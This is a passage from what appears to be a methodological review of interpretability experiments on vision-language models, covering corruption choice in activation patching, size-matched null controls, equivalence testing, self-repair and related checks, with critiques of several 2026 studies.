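| Strong noise | −1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Mild blur | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |

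Reporting only the last column would make the head seem far more important under blur, even though the raw recovery shows that its contribution is the same. Equal fractions can also represent very different numbers of logits, so a comparison needs both the fraction and the raw recovery.

Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by adjusting the noise scale or the blur radius until the corruptions have the same average total effect. They should do this before looking at individual components, on images held out from the comparison. Even then, an average drop of 2 logits could mean a drop of 2 on every image, or a drop of 4 on half of them and none on the rest. The share of answers that change helps distinguish these cases.

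It is harder to match the total effect of noise to that of a counterfactual image. Replacing a green banana with a yellow one might move the logit difference from 4 to −4, a total effect of 8. Noise may never bring the difference down to −4, because it removes the evidence for green without adding evidence for yellow. The experimenter can use a weaker edit, such as a yellowish-green banana, or compare how the two corruptions rank the components.

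Changing the input by the same amount each time is easier, but it does not equalise the effect. In *Where Hallucinations Live*, Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an early attention circuit in VLMs that convert images into entries from a fixed codebook. Because the lengths of the visual embeddings varied more than tenfold across the 25 models they tested, they chose a noise scale for each model that brought the average cosine similarity between clean and noisy embeddings closest to 0.5. For additive noise, this corresponds to about 1.73 standard deviations.

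They then measured how far the corrupted activations moved from the clean ones at each layer, relative to the length of the clean activations. Dropping visual tokens produced the same early peak as noise. Shuffling the tokens produced almost no divergence, although it changed the embeddings more than any other corruption they tested. Hegde and colleagues conclude that the early layers pool the content of the visual tokens regardless of their order. If so, the size of the change to the embeddings was a poor guide to its effect on these layers.

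Their patching experiments also used both noise and swapped images, but on different questions. The 200 noise examples came from POPE and the 300 image swaps from another benchmark, NaturalBench. A difference between the two sets of results could therefore come from the questions instead of the corruption.

Experimenters should also choose the main metric in advance. Three corruptions and three metrics give nine results, and it is easy to find some that agree. Metrics can also disagree widely. In one experiment in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, the restoration score was 0.08 out of 1 while the accuracy was 100%.

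In that experiment, the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-4B where a shape was in a simple drawing, but gave it an image of uniform noise instead. At every layer, they inserted the text-token activations from the run on the real drawing. The model's top answer was then "center" in 399 of 400 cases. This was not one of the four valid answers (top, bottom, left and right), so the probability of the correct answer hardly recovered. Among the valid answers, however, the correct one always scored highest. "Center" was also the top answer for 184 of the 400 undamaged drawings, so the noise was not the only source of the problem.

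Without patching, the model's answer to the noise image began with the token "now" in all 400 cases. *Pathways* treats this as an unrelated word, but it could be the first part of "nowhere", a sensible answer to a question about a shape that is not in the picture. Recording the next token would show whether the noise had disrupted the model's processing or only removed the shape.

### Three unnatural images and a realistic one

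*Pathways* repeated this test with black and white images, and also on photographs. It also ran a version with ordinary images, taking the text tokens from one picture and the image tokens from another. For questions about position in photographs, the second picture was a mirror image of the first. The table shows how often the answer followed the text tokens.

| Task | Noise image | Black image | White image | Another ordinary image |
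|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object, photographs | 81.9% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 3.3% |
| Relation between two objects, photographs | 94.9% | 95.1% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| Locating an object, photographs | 95.8% | 96.7% | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Recognising a shape, drawings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Relation between two shapes, drawings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Locating a shape, drawings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

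The researchers describe recovery as robust to the choice of corruption. This fits the questions about relations and location, where the three unnatural images gave results within one percentage point of each other. It fits object recognition in photographs less well, because noise caused 26 errors on that test's 144 questions and a black image caused 12.

The noise may have suggested other objects to the model, or it may have disrupted the later layers. The wrong answers could help distinguish these explanations, especially if they included objects that the model also reports when it describes the noise image alone. Accuracy on noise without patching would help too, but for photographs the study reports unpatched accuracy only with a black image (9.6% for recognition).

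The results disagree much more in the last column. The text tokens were enough to recognise most objects when the corruption was noise or a blank image, but when it was another ordinary image, the answer followed the text tokens in only 2 of 61 cases. A researcher who had tried only noise, all-black images and all-white images would have had three results supporting the claim that recognition depends on the text tokens, and all three would have been misleading about what the model does with an intact image.

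*Pathways* attributes the difference to a fallback route. Normally, the last position reads the object's identity directly from the image tokens. When those tokens contain nothing useful, the model can use a copy of the information stored in the text tokens. Blocking attention from the last position to the image tokens did not reduce recognition accuracy, which supports this explanation. Like the noise test, this blocking test shows what the model can do without the direct route.

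The ordinary images also have a limitation, because they create a conflict between the text tokens and the image tokens that does not occur in an unpatched run. In recognition tasks, the answer follows the image tokens when the two conflict, but the text tokens might still contribute when they agree. The evidence for a direct route is still fairly strong, because replacing the image tokens changed the answer even at late layers, while replacing the text tokens at any single layer had no effect.

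The result also depends on the prompt. When the question listed the possible answers, text tokens from another ordinary image did influence recognition in the middle layers. Experimenters therefore need to keep the wording constant when they compare corruptions. Golovanevsky and colleagues compared noise with realistic image pairs in BLIP and also found that different layers appeared to matter depending on which they used.

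### Two corruptions that both find almost nothing

In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) asked whether the image patches with the greatest causal effect are those that show the object in question. They restored activations in the image encoder one patch at a time and correlated the fraction restored with the overlap between the patch and a box drawn around the object.

In CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, the correlation was 0.062 across 100 examples with Gaussian noise. An experiment in six VLMs compared blur with a corruption based on diffusion models, which learn to remove gradually added Gaussian noise.

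| Model | Correlation, diffusion | Correlation, blur | Largest fraction restored, diffusion | Largest fraction restored, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.091 | 0.029 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.042 | −0.022 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| InternVL | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SmolVLM | 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.17 | −0.49 |

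Kumar S and colleagues conclude that causal importance and location are only weakly related, and that this result does not depend on one type of corruption. The change of sign in LLaVA-NeXT's correlation does little to weaken that conclusion. The change is larger than the variation between their ten runs, but a correlation of 0.042 accounts for only about 0.2% of the variance. SmolVLM's correlation also changed sign, but SmolVLM had only one run and both values were practically zero.

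A more serious problem is that their measure may be unable to detect a strong relationship. It divides the area that the patch and the box share by the total area they cover together. If a patch P lies entirely inside a box B, this gives

overlap = area of P / area of B.

A patch wholly inside a box that covers 20 patches therefore scores only 0.05. One of their examples of a mismatch is a patch that restored 0.718 of the effect and had an overlap of 0.049. That is almost exactly the score of a patch inside a box of about that size, so the example may show a match instead. They also report influential patches with zero overlap, which are better examples of a mismatch.

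The correlation can also be low when the model uses the right part of the image. Suppose an image has 196 patches, the object covers 20 of them, and the only patch with a causal effect is one of those 20. The correlation between causal effect and being inside the box is then

√[(1/196)(176/196) / ((20/196)(195/196))] ≈ 0.21.

This is still higher than the measured correlations but far from 1, even though every causally important patch is in the right place. A positive control, such as an image where one known region determines the answer, would show what correlation to expect from a model that uses the object's location. Without one, two near-zero correlations might agree only because neither test can detect the relationship well.

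The effects of individual patches may also differ between corruptions. When blur replaced the diffusion corruption, the largest fraction restored fell from 0.95 to 0.64 in LLaVA-1.5 and rose from 0.54 to 0.80 in Qwen-2.5. The Qwen-2.5 value under diffusion had a standard deviation of 0.38 between runs, so part of that rise may be random. Kumar S and colleagues compare only summaries, and two corruptions could both give correlations near zero while identifying entirely different patches. A direct test would correlate the effects of the same patches under the two corruptions.

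They also do not report the total effect of each corruption, so it is unclear whether SmolVLM's value of −0.49 means that the restoration was harmful or only that the total effect was very small.

### Replacements chosen for an engineering goal

Engineers also compare ways of replacing visual activations, but often to make a model faster or more accurate. In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) tried to skip computation on visual tokens by replacing the outputs of the attention and MLP projections at these tokens with fixed vectors. They started at the first layer and added one layer at a time. The original visual embeddings stayed in the sequence, so later layers could still use them.

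Chowdhury and colleagues tried four replacements in Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions about spatial relations, the presence of objects, and science. The average activation preserved accuracy most consistently across the early layers. Zeros and Gaussian noise caused larger immediate drops in accuracy, especially on the science questions. An activation drawn at random from a real visual token did about as well as the average in some layers but was less stable. They show these results as curves, without numerical values.

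Their description suggests that each random replacement used a single real activation, which may explain the instability. That instability is a good reason for an engineer who needs one reliable vector to choose the average. In a causal experiment, researchers can draw many real activations and average the results, as in ordinary resampling.

None of the four replacements depends on the picture in the current question, so all of them remove the same picture-specific output from the selected layers. If zeros or noise reduce accuracy more than the average does, the additional drop must come from the inserted values. At layers where noise reduces accuracy but the average does not, a noise experiment would make visual computation look important even though the model can do without it.

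As with optimal ablation, the replacement that causes the smallest drop isn't necessarily the most natural one. Another part of the model may also compensate for the missing computation, which may explain a poor result from the full pruning method. Chowdhury and colleagues searched for replaceable layers from both ends of the network, using 100 validation examples and, in one setting, a tolerance of 5%. They tested the early and late layers separately, but when they replaced both groups together, accuracy in reading text from images fell from 77.3% to 18.2% on the full test set. Each group may have been dispensable only while the other was working, although the small validation set could also have contributed to the drop.

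*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had nearly the opposite aim. Its method runs LLaVA-1.5 with and without visual features at each step of an answer, compares the probabilities of the next word, and penalises words that the image does not make more likely. For this purpose, a useful replacement produces a clear contrast with the original image.

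They compared four replacements on a subset of MMHal-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model rates open-ended answers. Higher scores are better:

| Replacement for the visual features | Score |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 3.55 |
| A vector trained to represent the absence of an image | 3.48 |
| The same visual tokens in shuffled order | 3.22 |
| Gaussian noise with the same variance | 3.15 |

Zeros and the trained vector have similar scores, and Zhao and colleagues argue from this that zeros do not produce a spurious signal by creating unnatural activations. This is weak evidence, because the trained vector may be unnatural too. Two replacements can also improve the answers equally while penalising different words. Correlating the penalties word by word would test whether the two replacements measure the same thing.

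They suggest that shuffled tokens and noise did worse because both leave some visual information in place. This is plausible for shuffled tokens, which keep the content of every patch, but it does not explain the result for noise, which replaced the features completely and matched only their variance. The noise may have acted as misleading content, or its randomness may have made the comparison less reliable.

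The ranking is uncertain because the full benchmark has only 96 questions. Assuming individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average over all 96 would have a standard error of 0.2, and the average over a subset would be less precise. The difference of 0.07 between zeros and the trained vector could easily be due to chance, and the difference of 0.40 between zeros and noise is not decisive.

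Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the signal from zeros identifies hallucinated objects. On 50 photographs, it separated hallucinated from correct words with a score of 0.588, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They report that it outperformed the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, which scored 0.380. But a score below 0.5 means that entropy ranks the words in the wrong order, and reversing the ranking gives 0.620, which is better than the signal from zeros. The test therefore does not show that the signal identifies hallucinations better than uncertainty does.

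Zeros were among the worse replacements in the study by Chowdhury and colleagues but had the highest score in the one by Zhao and colleagues. These results are compatible because the first study scored replacements higher if they changed the answer little, while the second scored them higher if they made a useful contrast. A causal experiment needs a replacement that removes the information under study and disturbs little else, and neither study directly measured whether its replacements did this. Zhao and colleagues call their method diagnostic, not causal.

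### Interpreting agreement and disagreement

The table assumes that the experimenter has matched the total effects where possible and repeated any random corruption often enough to estimate its variation.

| Pattern | What one can conclude |
|---|---|
| Noise and a realistic counterfactual mark the same component | The component probably carries the property that differs between the two images, and an artifact of noise alone is unlikely. |
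| Noise, zeros and blank images agree, and nobody has tried a realistic image | The result does not depend on the details of the corruption, but all of them may activate the same backup route or disrupt the same layers. |
| Noise and blank images mark a component, but a realistic counterfactual does not | The component may serve as a backup, carry something that both realistic images share, or owe its effect to disruption. The recognition results in *Pathways* fit the first explanation. |
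| A realistic counterfactual marks a component, but noise does not | Noise may have left the property readable or disrupted the components that use it. The result for noise is not evidence that the component is irrelevant. |
| Raw recovery agrees, but the fraction restored does not | The component contributes about the same amount, and the corruptions differ in total effect. |
| The ranking of components agrees, but the sizes of their effects do not | The order of importance is more reliable than any particular percentage. |
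| Replacements that contain no information about the current image cause different drops | The additional damage comes from the inserted values, not from the loss of visual information. |
| Every corruption gives a result near zero | Nothing firm, until a positive control shows that the test can detect a real effect. |

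## Controls for the size and place of a perturbation

Even if several corruptions identify the same component as important, the network may just be fragile at that point. Suppose an experimenter replaces the output of one attention layer with its average, and the logit difference for the green banana falls from 4 to 1. The drop may be due to the loss of information in the layer's output. But if adding a meaningless vector of the same length as that change at the same place also lowers the logit difference to 1, the drop is not evidence that the model needed what the layer computed.

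Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, propose a control called a size-matched null, which is a perturbation with the same size and place as the real one but unrelated to what the component computed. Their preprint is about image classifiers, so it does not show how well the method carries over to VLMs.

### How to build the null

Kousar and Zia apply the control to mean ablation. For each attention layer or similar block, the procedure has five steps:

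1. Run the model on 256 reference images and average the block's output over images and tokens, separately for each channel (each dimension of the vector). Call this average x̄.
2. On a test image, the block outputs x. Replacing x with x̄ is the same as adding the perturbation Δ = x̄ − x.
3. Rearrange the channels of Δ in a random order to obtain the shuffled perturbation ΠΔ. Use the same order for every image and token.
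4. Add Δ in one run and ΠΔ in another, at the same block, and record the accuracy of each.
5. Subtract one accuracy from the other. Repeat with ten random orders and average the results.

A second version of the null keeps every value in its own channel but flips the sign of a random half of them. An invented block with four channels shows both versions:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
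|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block output x | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average x̄ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Real perturbation Δ | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Shuffled perturbation | 0 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Sign-flipped perturbation | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Output after the real ablation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output after the shuffled null | 3 | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| Output after the sign-flip null | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

All three perturbations have a length of √6, or about 2.45. The real ablation removes everything specific to the image, whereas the shuffled null keeps the original output in the sum and adds a perturbation of the same length. If both do equal damage, removing the image-specific information was no more harmful than disturbing the output by the same amount.

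The sign-flip null is less distinct from the real ablation than the shuffled null is. It sets the channel to its average where the sign stays the same, as the ablation does, and doubles the channel's distance from the average where the sign changes. Kousar and Zia therefore use it only to check the shuffled null.

They call the difference in damage the content effect:

C = 100 × average over images of (correct under the null − correct under the real ablation).

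"Correct" is 1 if the model's top answer is right and 0 otherwise. C is in percentage points, and a positive value means the real ablation does more damage than the null.

### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

If C does not differ significantly from zero, the block's content may not matter, or the experiment may be too small to detect its effect. Suppose that C is 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.4. The 90% confidence interval then runs from −0.56 to +0.76. The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with an effect of half a point.

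Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend an equivalence test for such cases. The researcher first chooses a margin X, below which an effect would be too small to matter, then tests separately whether the data rule out an effect above +X and an effect below −X. If both effects are ruled out at the 5% level, the researcher can call the effect practically equivalent to zero. This happens exactly when the 90% interval lies between −X and +X.

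The result depends on the margin, so researchers should choose it before they see the data and explain the choice. Kousar and Zia used 0.10 points, partly because the damage from a single block's null typically varied by about 0.05 points between random orders. They fixed the margin after a pilot with one random order per block but before the main runs, so the choice was not fully independent of the data.

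### What the test found in image classifiers

MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence while updating a running state. Kousar and Zia tested three sizes (T, S and B) on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard classification dataset. Their controls were DeiT-Small and Swin-T, which have attention but no Mamba blocks. DeiT-Small is a plain vision transformer, while Swin-T restricts attention to local windows and lowers the resolution in stages.

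| Model | Average damage per block | Average content effect | Largest effect, real ablation worse | Largest effect, null worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.04 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.07 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.11 | 4.22 | 8.75 |

For MambaVision-T, the 90% interval for the average content effect was −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points of accuracy, well inside the margin. The most damaging single ablation in this model lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, so a standard analysis would have ranked that block as the most important. However, the shuffled null for the same block lowered accuracy slightly more, by 1.29 points.

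The average alone is weak evidence because positive and negative effects cancel. In DeiT-Small, the average was only −0.11, although individual layers had content effects of 4.2 and −8.7 points. The equivalence result for MambaVision-T also applies only to the average over its 12 blocks, because the confidence intervals for most individual blocks extend beyond the equivalence margin.

Another reason for the small content effects is that removing any one MambaVision block does little damage. If an ablation costs only 0.1 points, its content effect cannot be +1 point unless the null improves accuracy. Kousar and Zia therefore also report the content share

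R = √(sum of C² / sum of d²),

where d is the damage from each real ablation and the sums run over all blocks. They first subtract the part of C² that they expect from sampling noise. In accuracy, R was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.42 for S and 0.25 for B, compared with 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. Relative to the damage, content therefore mattered about as much in MambaVision-T as in Swin-T. The study supports the claim that single blocks of MambaVision do little damage and that most of it follows from the size and place of the perturbation. It does not support the stronger claim that hybrid models lack content effects found in other networks.

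Fragility varied widely from place to place. Kousar and Zia compared two blocks whose perturbations were both about 0.19 times as long as the model's running vector at that point. Ablating the first, an attention block, lowered the score by 0.58 points, while ablating the second, a Mamba block, lowered it by only 0.08. The attention blocks always come later within a stage, so either block type or depth could explain the difference.

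The conclusion also depends on the metric. When Kousar and Zia measured the log-probability of the correct class, almost every block of MambaVision-T differed significantly from its null, by up to 0.1. The rank of the correct class among the 1,000 classes hardly differed, so they attribute the differences to changes in confidence. A logit difference can also change with confidence alone, because scaling down all logits reduces it without changing the order of the answers.

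### When the null is harsher than the ablation

In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the real ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the shuffled null a drop of 10.1. Shuffling can put large values into channels that normally hold small ones, so the null can be less natural than the perturbation it is meant to match.

*Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) studied how training on images changes a language model's weights. The researchers added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They scaled the noise to match the size of the difference between this model's weights and those of the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The noise lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test by 61.4 points, whereas the real VLM scored only 9.6 points lower than the original model. The experiment changed weights instead of activations, but it shows that a random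 change can do much more damage than a learned one of the same size.

A null that disturbs the network too much can hide a real content effect. Suppose mean ablation lowers the banana's logit difference by 3, of which 2 come from lost information and 1 from disturbance. If the null also lowers it by 3, C is zero even though the information mattered.

Kousar and Zia test whether misplaced large values explain the result by using the sign-flip null, which does not move values between channels. In MambaVision-T, the average content effect under this null was −0.005 points, with a 90% interval of −0.036 to +0.030, so that explanation is unlikely. However, both nulls disrupt the correlations between channels, so they could still share an error.

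Kousar and Zia also resampled each block's output, replacing it with the same block's output for another image. This ranked the 12 blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did (rank correlation 0.96), but the average drop was 0.18 points larger. The difference between two random outputs is typically √2 times as long as the difference between one output and the average. They argue that this larger perturbation explains the additional damage, but the wrong content from the other image could also explain it. The similar ranking is weak support for the fragility account. Both methods remove the information specific to the current image, so their rankings should agree whether the damage comes from lost information or from fragility.

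A more natural null might use two unrelated images. The experimenter could subtract the block's output on one from its output on the other, scale the difference to the length of Δ, and add it to the current output. This preserves the correlations between channels found in real differences and keeps the original output in the sum. The result might still be an activation that no image produces, and the difference might carry misleading content, so this null would complement the others, not replace them.

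The reference average should also come from images like the test images. When Kousar and Zia ran MambaVision-T on larger images, the mean content effect was +0.23 points with reference averages computed at the new size, but close to zero with reference averages from smaller images. The mismatched averages added the same kind of disturbance to the real ablation and the null, which hid the difference between them.

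Some experiments need controls that match the real perturbation in effect rather than length. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested whether language models report a "pain" vector that researchers added to their activations. A model might react only to the disruption, so the researchers rescaled random vectors until they changed the next-token probabilities as much as the pain vector did, to within 3%. They could then compare the models' reports at equal disruption. This matching would not work for a content effect measured on the same output, because the control and the real perturbation would do nearly equal damage by design.

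### Redundancy and self-repair

A block can have a content effect near zero even when the model uses what the block computes, because other components may supply the same information. They may already supply it in the clean run (redundancy), or later components may change their output after the damage and partly make up for it (self-repair).

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model that completed factual statements. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the top answer by applying the model's output layer to that layer's output alone. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the answer's logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers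 also lose the original output.

In the examples examined closely, removing an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. Later MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network, so self-repair does not require training with missing components.

In the banana example, self-repair can be calculated as

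self-repair = lost direct contribution − fall in the logit difference.

If a head directly contributes 2 to a logit difference of 4, and removing the head lowers the difference only to 3.5, the rest of the network has compensated for 1.5. The ablation would then show only a quarter of the head's direct contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation, called self-repair, for individual attention heads on a million tokens of ordinary text. It found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families and sizes, but the compensation was incomplete.

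Removing several components together can reveal what single ablations miss. Kousar and Zia removed all six Mamba blocks or all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T at once, with these losses in accuracy (percentage points):

| Blocks | Sum of single ablations | Ablated together | Null, separate shuffles | Null, shared shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1.1 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Attention | 3.0 | 20.6 | 4.2 | 7.8 |

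Across the three model sizes, removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the single ablations. Any group of perturbations might compound to some extent, so the comparison with a null is essential here too. Two perturbations of length 1 add up to length 2 if they point in the same direction, but only to about 1.41 if they are at right angles. Separate shuffles destroy this alignment between blocks. A shared shuffle preserves it, because rearranging two vectors in the same way leaves their dot product unchanged:

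(Πa)·(Πb) = a·b.

The content effect was still 2.1 points for the Mamba blocks and 12.8 for the attention blocks when measured against the shared shuffle. The attention blocks therefore carry a lot of content together, although most showed no clear content effect individually. Alignment explained most of the compounding for pairs of blocks. Only one of the four pairs with the strongest interaction did significantly more damage than its shared-shuffle null.

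*Text Capability Loss* found similar compounding inside a VLM. The researchers weakened three sets of normalisation scaling factors in the language model of Qwen3-VL-8B by replacing the ten largest in each layer with the layer's average. The instruction-following score fell by 44.4 points when they changed all three sets together, while the losses from changing each set alone added up to 20.0. Without a matched null for the combined change, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from redundancy and how much from accumulated disturbance.

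In restoration experiments, by contrast, redundancy makes the joint effect smaller than the sum of the individual effects, because the sum counts shared information more than once. This may be why Liu and colleagues found a joint effect smaller than the sum.

### Applying the null to visual tokens

*How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) replaced the activations of an object's visual tokens at one layer with the average over all visual tokens in the same image, and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. It also repeated the analysis with zeros to test whether the result depends on the replacement value. Both replacements disturb the same place and remove the same information, so a researcher could still add a control for the size and place of the perturbation.

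To construct a size-matched null, let hᵢ be the activation of object token i and m the average. Then

real ablation: hᵢ + (m − hᵢ) = m

size-matched null: hᵢ + Π(m − hᵢ).

Each token receives a disturbance of the same length as the change made by ablating that token, and using the same shuffle for all object tokens preserves the alignment between their disturbances. The null resembles additive noise at k = 1, measured relative to the part of the activation that distinguishes the token from the average. The earlier calculation showed that such noise leaves much of the original signal intact.

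The following results are invented. The clean logit difference for "green" minus "yellow" is 4, and damage is the fall from that value.

| Layer | Damage from mean ablation | Damage from the null (ten shuffles) | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

The null suggests that the answer depends on the content of the banana's tokens at layer 5, while at layer 15 almost any disturbance as large as the ablation would change the answer. The ablation alone would make the tokens seem equally important at both layers. To conclude that their content no longer matters at layer 15, the experimenter would also need an equivalence test, the sign-flip null, and a joint ablation with other tokens that might hold the colour.

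No VLM study seems to have applied this exact null to visual tokens, but some have used related controls. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) removed one direction, its "VL axis", from the activations in the first eight layers of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. The effect was 15.2 percentage points, compared with an average of −1.9 points (standard deviation 3.6) for 20 random directions scaled to change each token's activation by the same length. The size of the change alone is therefore unlikely to explain the effect, although the study concerned reasoning about text.

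*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) added a vector derived from a language model to a VLM's activations and found that random vectors of the same length did not reproduce the resulting improvement in benchmark scores. This control is an easier test to pass because random perturbations seldom improve accuracy.

A comparison between perturbations of equal length can still be confounded if they differ in another way. In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features, to the image tokens of Qwen3-VL-8B. Doubling one set of features raised test accuracy by 0.37 points. Scaling a larger set by a factor chosen to give the same perturbation length lowered accuracy by 1.71 points. Zhou concludes that the features interfere with one another. However,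 that factor was 0.5, which in the study's formula halves the features instead of amplifying them. If the features are useful, halving them could lower accuracy without any interference.

### Random heads and irrelevant tokens

Another way to control for general damage is to disturb other components at the same depth. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, selected 100 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend to the relevant image region while the model processes the words of the question. They stopped these heads from attending to the image and compared the damage with that from doing the same to 250 random sets, each with as many heads in every layer as the selected set.

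Kadir and Sonntag's score is the drop in the probability of the correct answer with the right image, minus the drop with an unrelated image. The selected heads scored 0.126, while the random sets scored about zero (standard deviation 0.007). Random heads may attend little to the image, in which case blocking that attention barely disturbs them. Kadir and Sonntag therefore also tested the 100 heads that attend most to the image, which scored −0.002. This makes it unlikely that the selected heads mattered only because blocking them caused a larger disturbance.

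They found no such advantage in a steering test, which forced the heads to attend to one part of an image and measured how far the answer shifted to match it. The same selected heads scored 0.148, and the average of 20 random sets was 0.147. Across all their selections, individual random sets scored between −0.34 and +0.84, so a study with only one random set could have found a large difference in either direction.

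The number of random sets also limits the statistical evidence. If b of R random sets score at least as high as the selected set, then

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1).

With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is too high to remain significant after correction for 12 comparisons. With 250 sets, it is 0.004. Kousar and Zia likewise found that results from a single shuffle can be misleading. They measured a content effect of 1.65 points for the first block of Swin-T with one random order, but 0.32 with ten.

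For visual tokens, the equivalent control is to disturb tokens that the question does not concern. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the tokens covering an object with an average embedding and compared the result with replacing the same number of random tokens, using three random selections. Replacing the object tokens reduced performance much more. However, the two disturbances may differ in size even when the number of tokens is equal. If the random tokens show plain sky or wall and lie close to the average embedding, replacing them changes very little. Experimenters should report the length of both perturbations, or choose background tokens that lie about as far from the average as the object tokens.

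*CircuitProbe* (2025), a study of video-language models, also compared removing object tokens with removing either tokens that had unusually long vectors or larger control sets. Removing the object tokens did much more damage, so the number of tokens removed does not explain the result.

### A question that needs no image

The experimenter should also ask a question that can be answered without the image, such as "What is the capital of France?", using the same image, the same corruption and a similar answer format. If corrupting the image tokens prevents the VLM from answering this question too, the corruption has disrupted more than vision.

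The control must be able to show damage. Kadir and Sonntag first used pictures that contained none of the offered answers, but the model was already near chance on these, so its accuracy had little room to fall. They then used multiple-choice questions that the model could answer from the text alone, each shown with an irrelevant photograph. Blocking the selected heads' attention to the image changed the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.00001. Blocking the same heads' attention to the text lowered it by 0.645, which confirms that the control could detect damage to these heads.

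The experimenter should also record the logit difference on the control question, because it is more sensitive than a probability close to 1. An unchanged logit difference still does not rule out every side effect, because the model may rely on attention heads for a visual question that it does not use for the control question.

### Unchanged runs and several strengths

Before any of these comparisons, the experimenter should run the full intervention code without changing the activations, for example by overwriting each one with its own stored value. The output should match the unmodified model's except for rounding differences. In Kousar and Zia's check, every prediction was identical and the output distributions diverged by 8 × 10⁻⁷. A larger difference would suggest a programming error, such as patching the wrong position or restoring an activation at the wrong point relative to normalisation.

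Repeating the perturbation at several strengths gives a dose-response curve. For the banana, the experimenter could add noise at k = 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 to the object tokens, and then to background tokens. If the curves differ even at low strengths, the result does not depend on one extreme setting. If both curves collapse suddenly at the same strength, that would suggest general disruption. A smooth curve by itself is weak evidence, because random perturbations also tend to do more damage as they grow. Zhou found that the share of changed answers rose almost linearly as the selected features were amplified, and took this as a sign of precise control. Amplifying random features in the same way would show whether the pattern is specific to the selected ones.

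The experimenter can also keep the length fixed and vary the direction. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) did this in a language model that solved maths problems. The researchers took about 65,000 patches that had each produced a correct answer and replaced the patched activation h with

‖h‖ (αĥ + √(1 − α²) û),

where ĥ is the direction of h, û is a random direction at right angles to it, and α is the cosine similarity to the original. The success rate fell steadily as α decreased, and was 20.7% at α = 0, where only the length of the original remained. About a fifth of the successful patches therefore did not need the original direction, and an experimenter who tested only the real activation would have credited its content with all of them.

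## Testing whether an intervention worked through the model's own mechanism

A size-matched null can show that a patch worked because of what the inserted activation contained, but not that this content reached the answer by the model's usual route, since a hidden pathway can also respond to content. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two routes by measuring how unnatural the altered activation is and by examining what the later layers do with it.

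### Measuring distance from the natural distribution

A distance measure compares an altered activation h with natural activations x₁, …, x_N, which the model computes at the same layer and position on real inputs. The simplest measure is the nearest-neighbour distance, the smallest value of ‖h − xᵢ‖. In a space with thousands of dimensions, natural activations can also lie far from their neighbours, so this distance is hard to interpret without comparing it with the distances between natural activations and their own nearest neighbours.

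The Mahalanobis distance, introduced earlier for two coordinates, has the general form

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where μ is the mean of the natural activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. With fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a preprint that tests several of these measures, therefore compute the distance in the 200 directions in which natural activations vary most. They then add a term for the part of h outside those directions.

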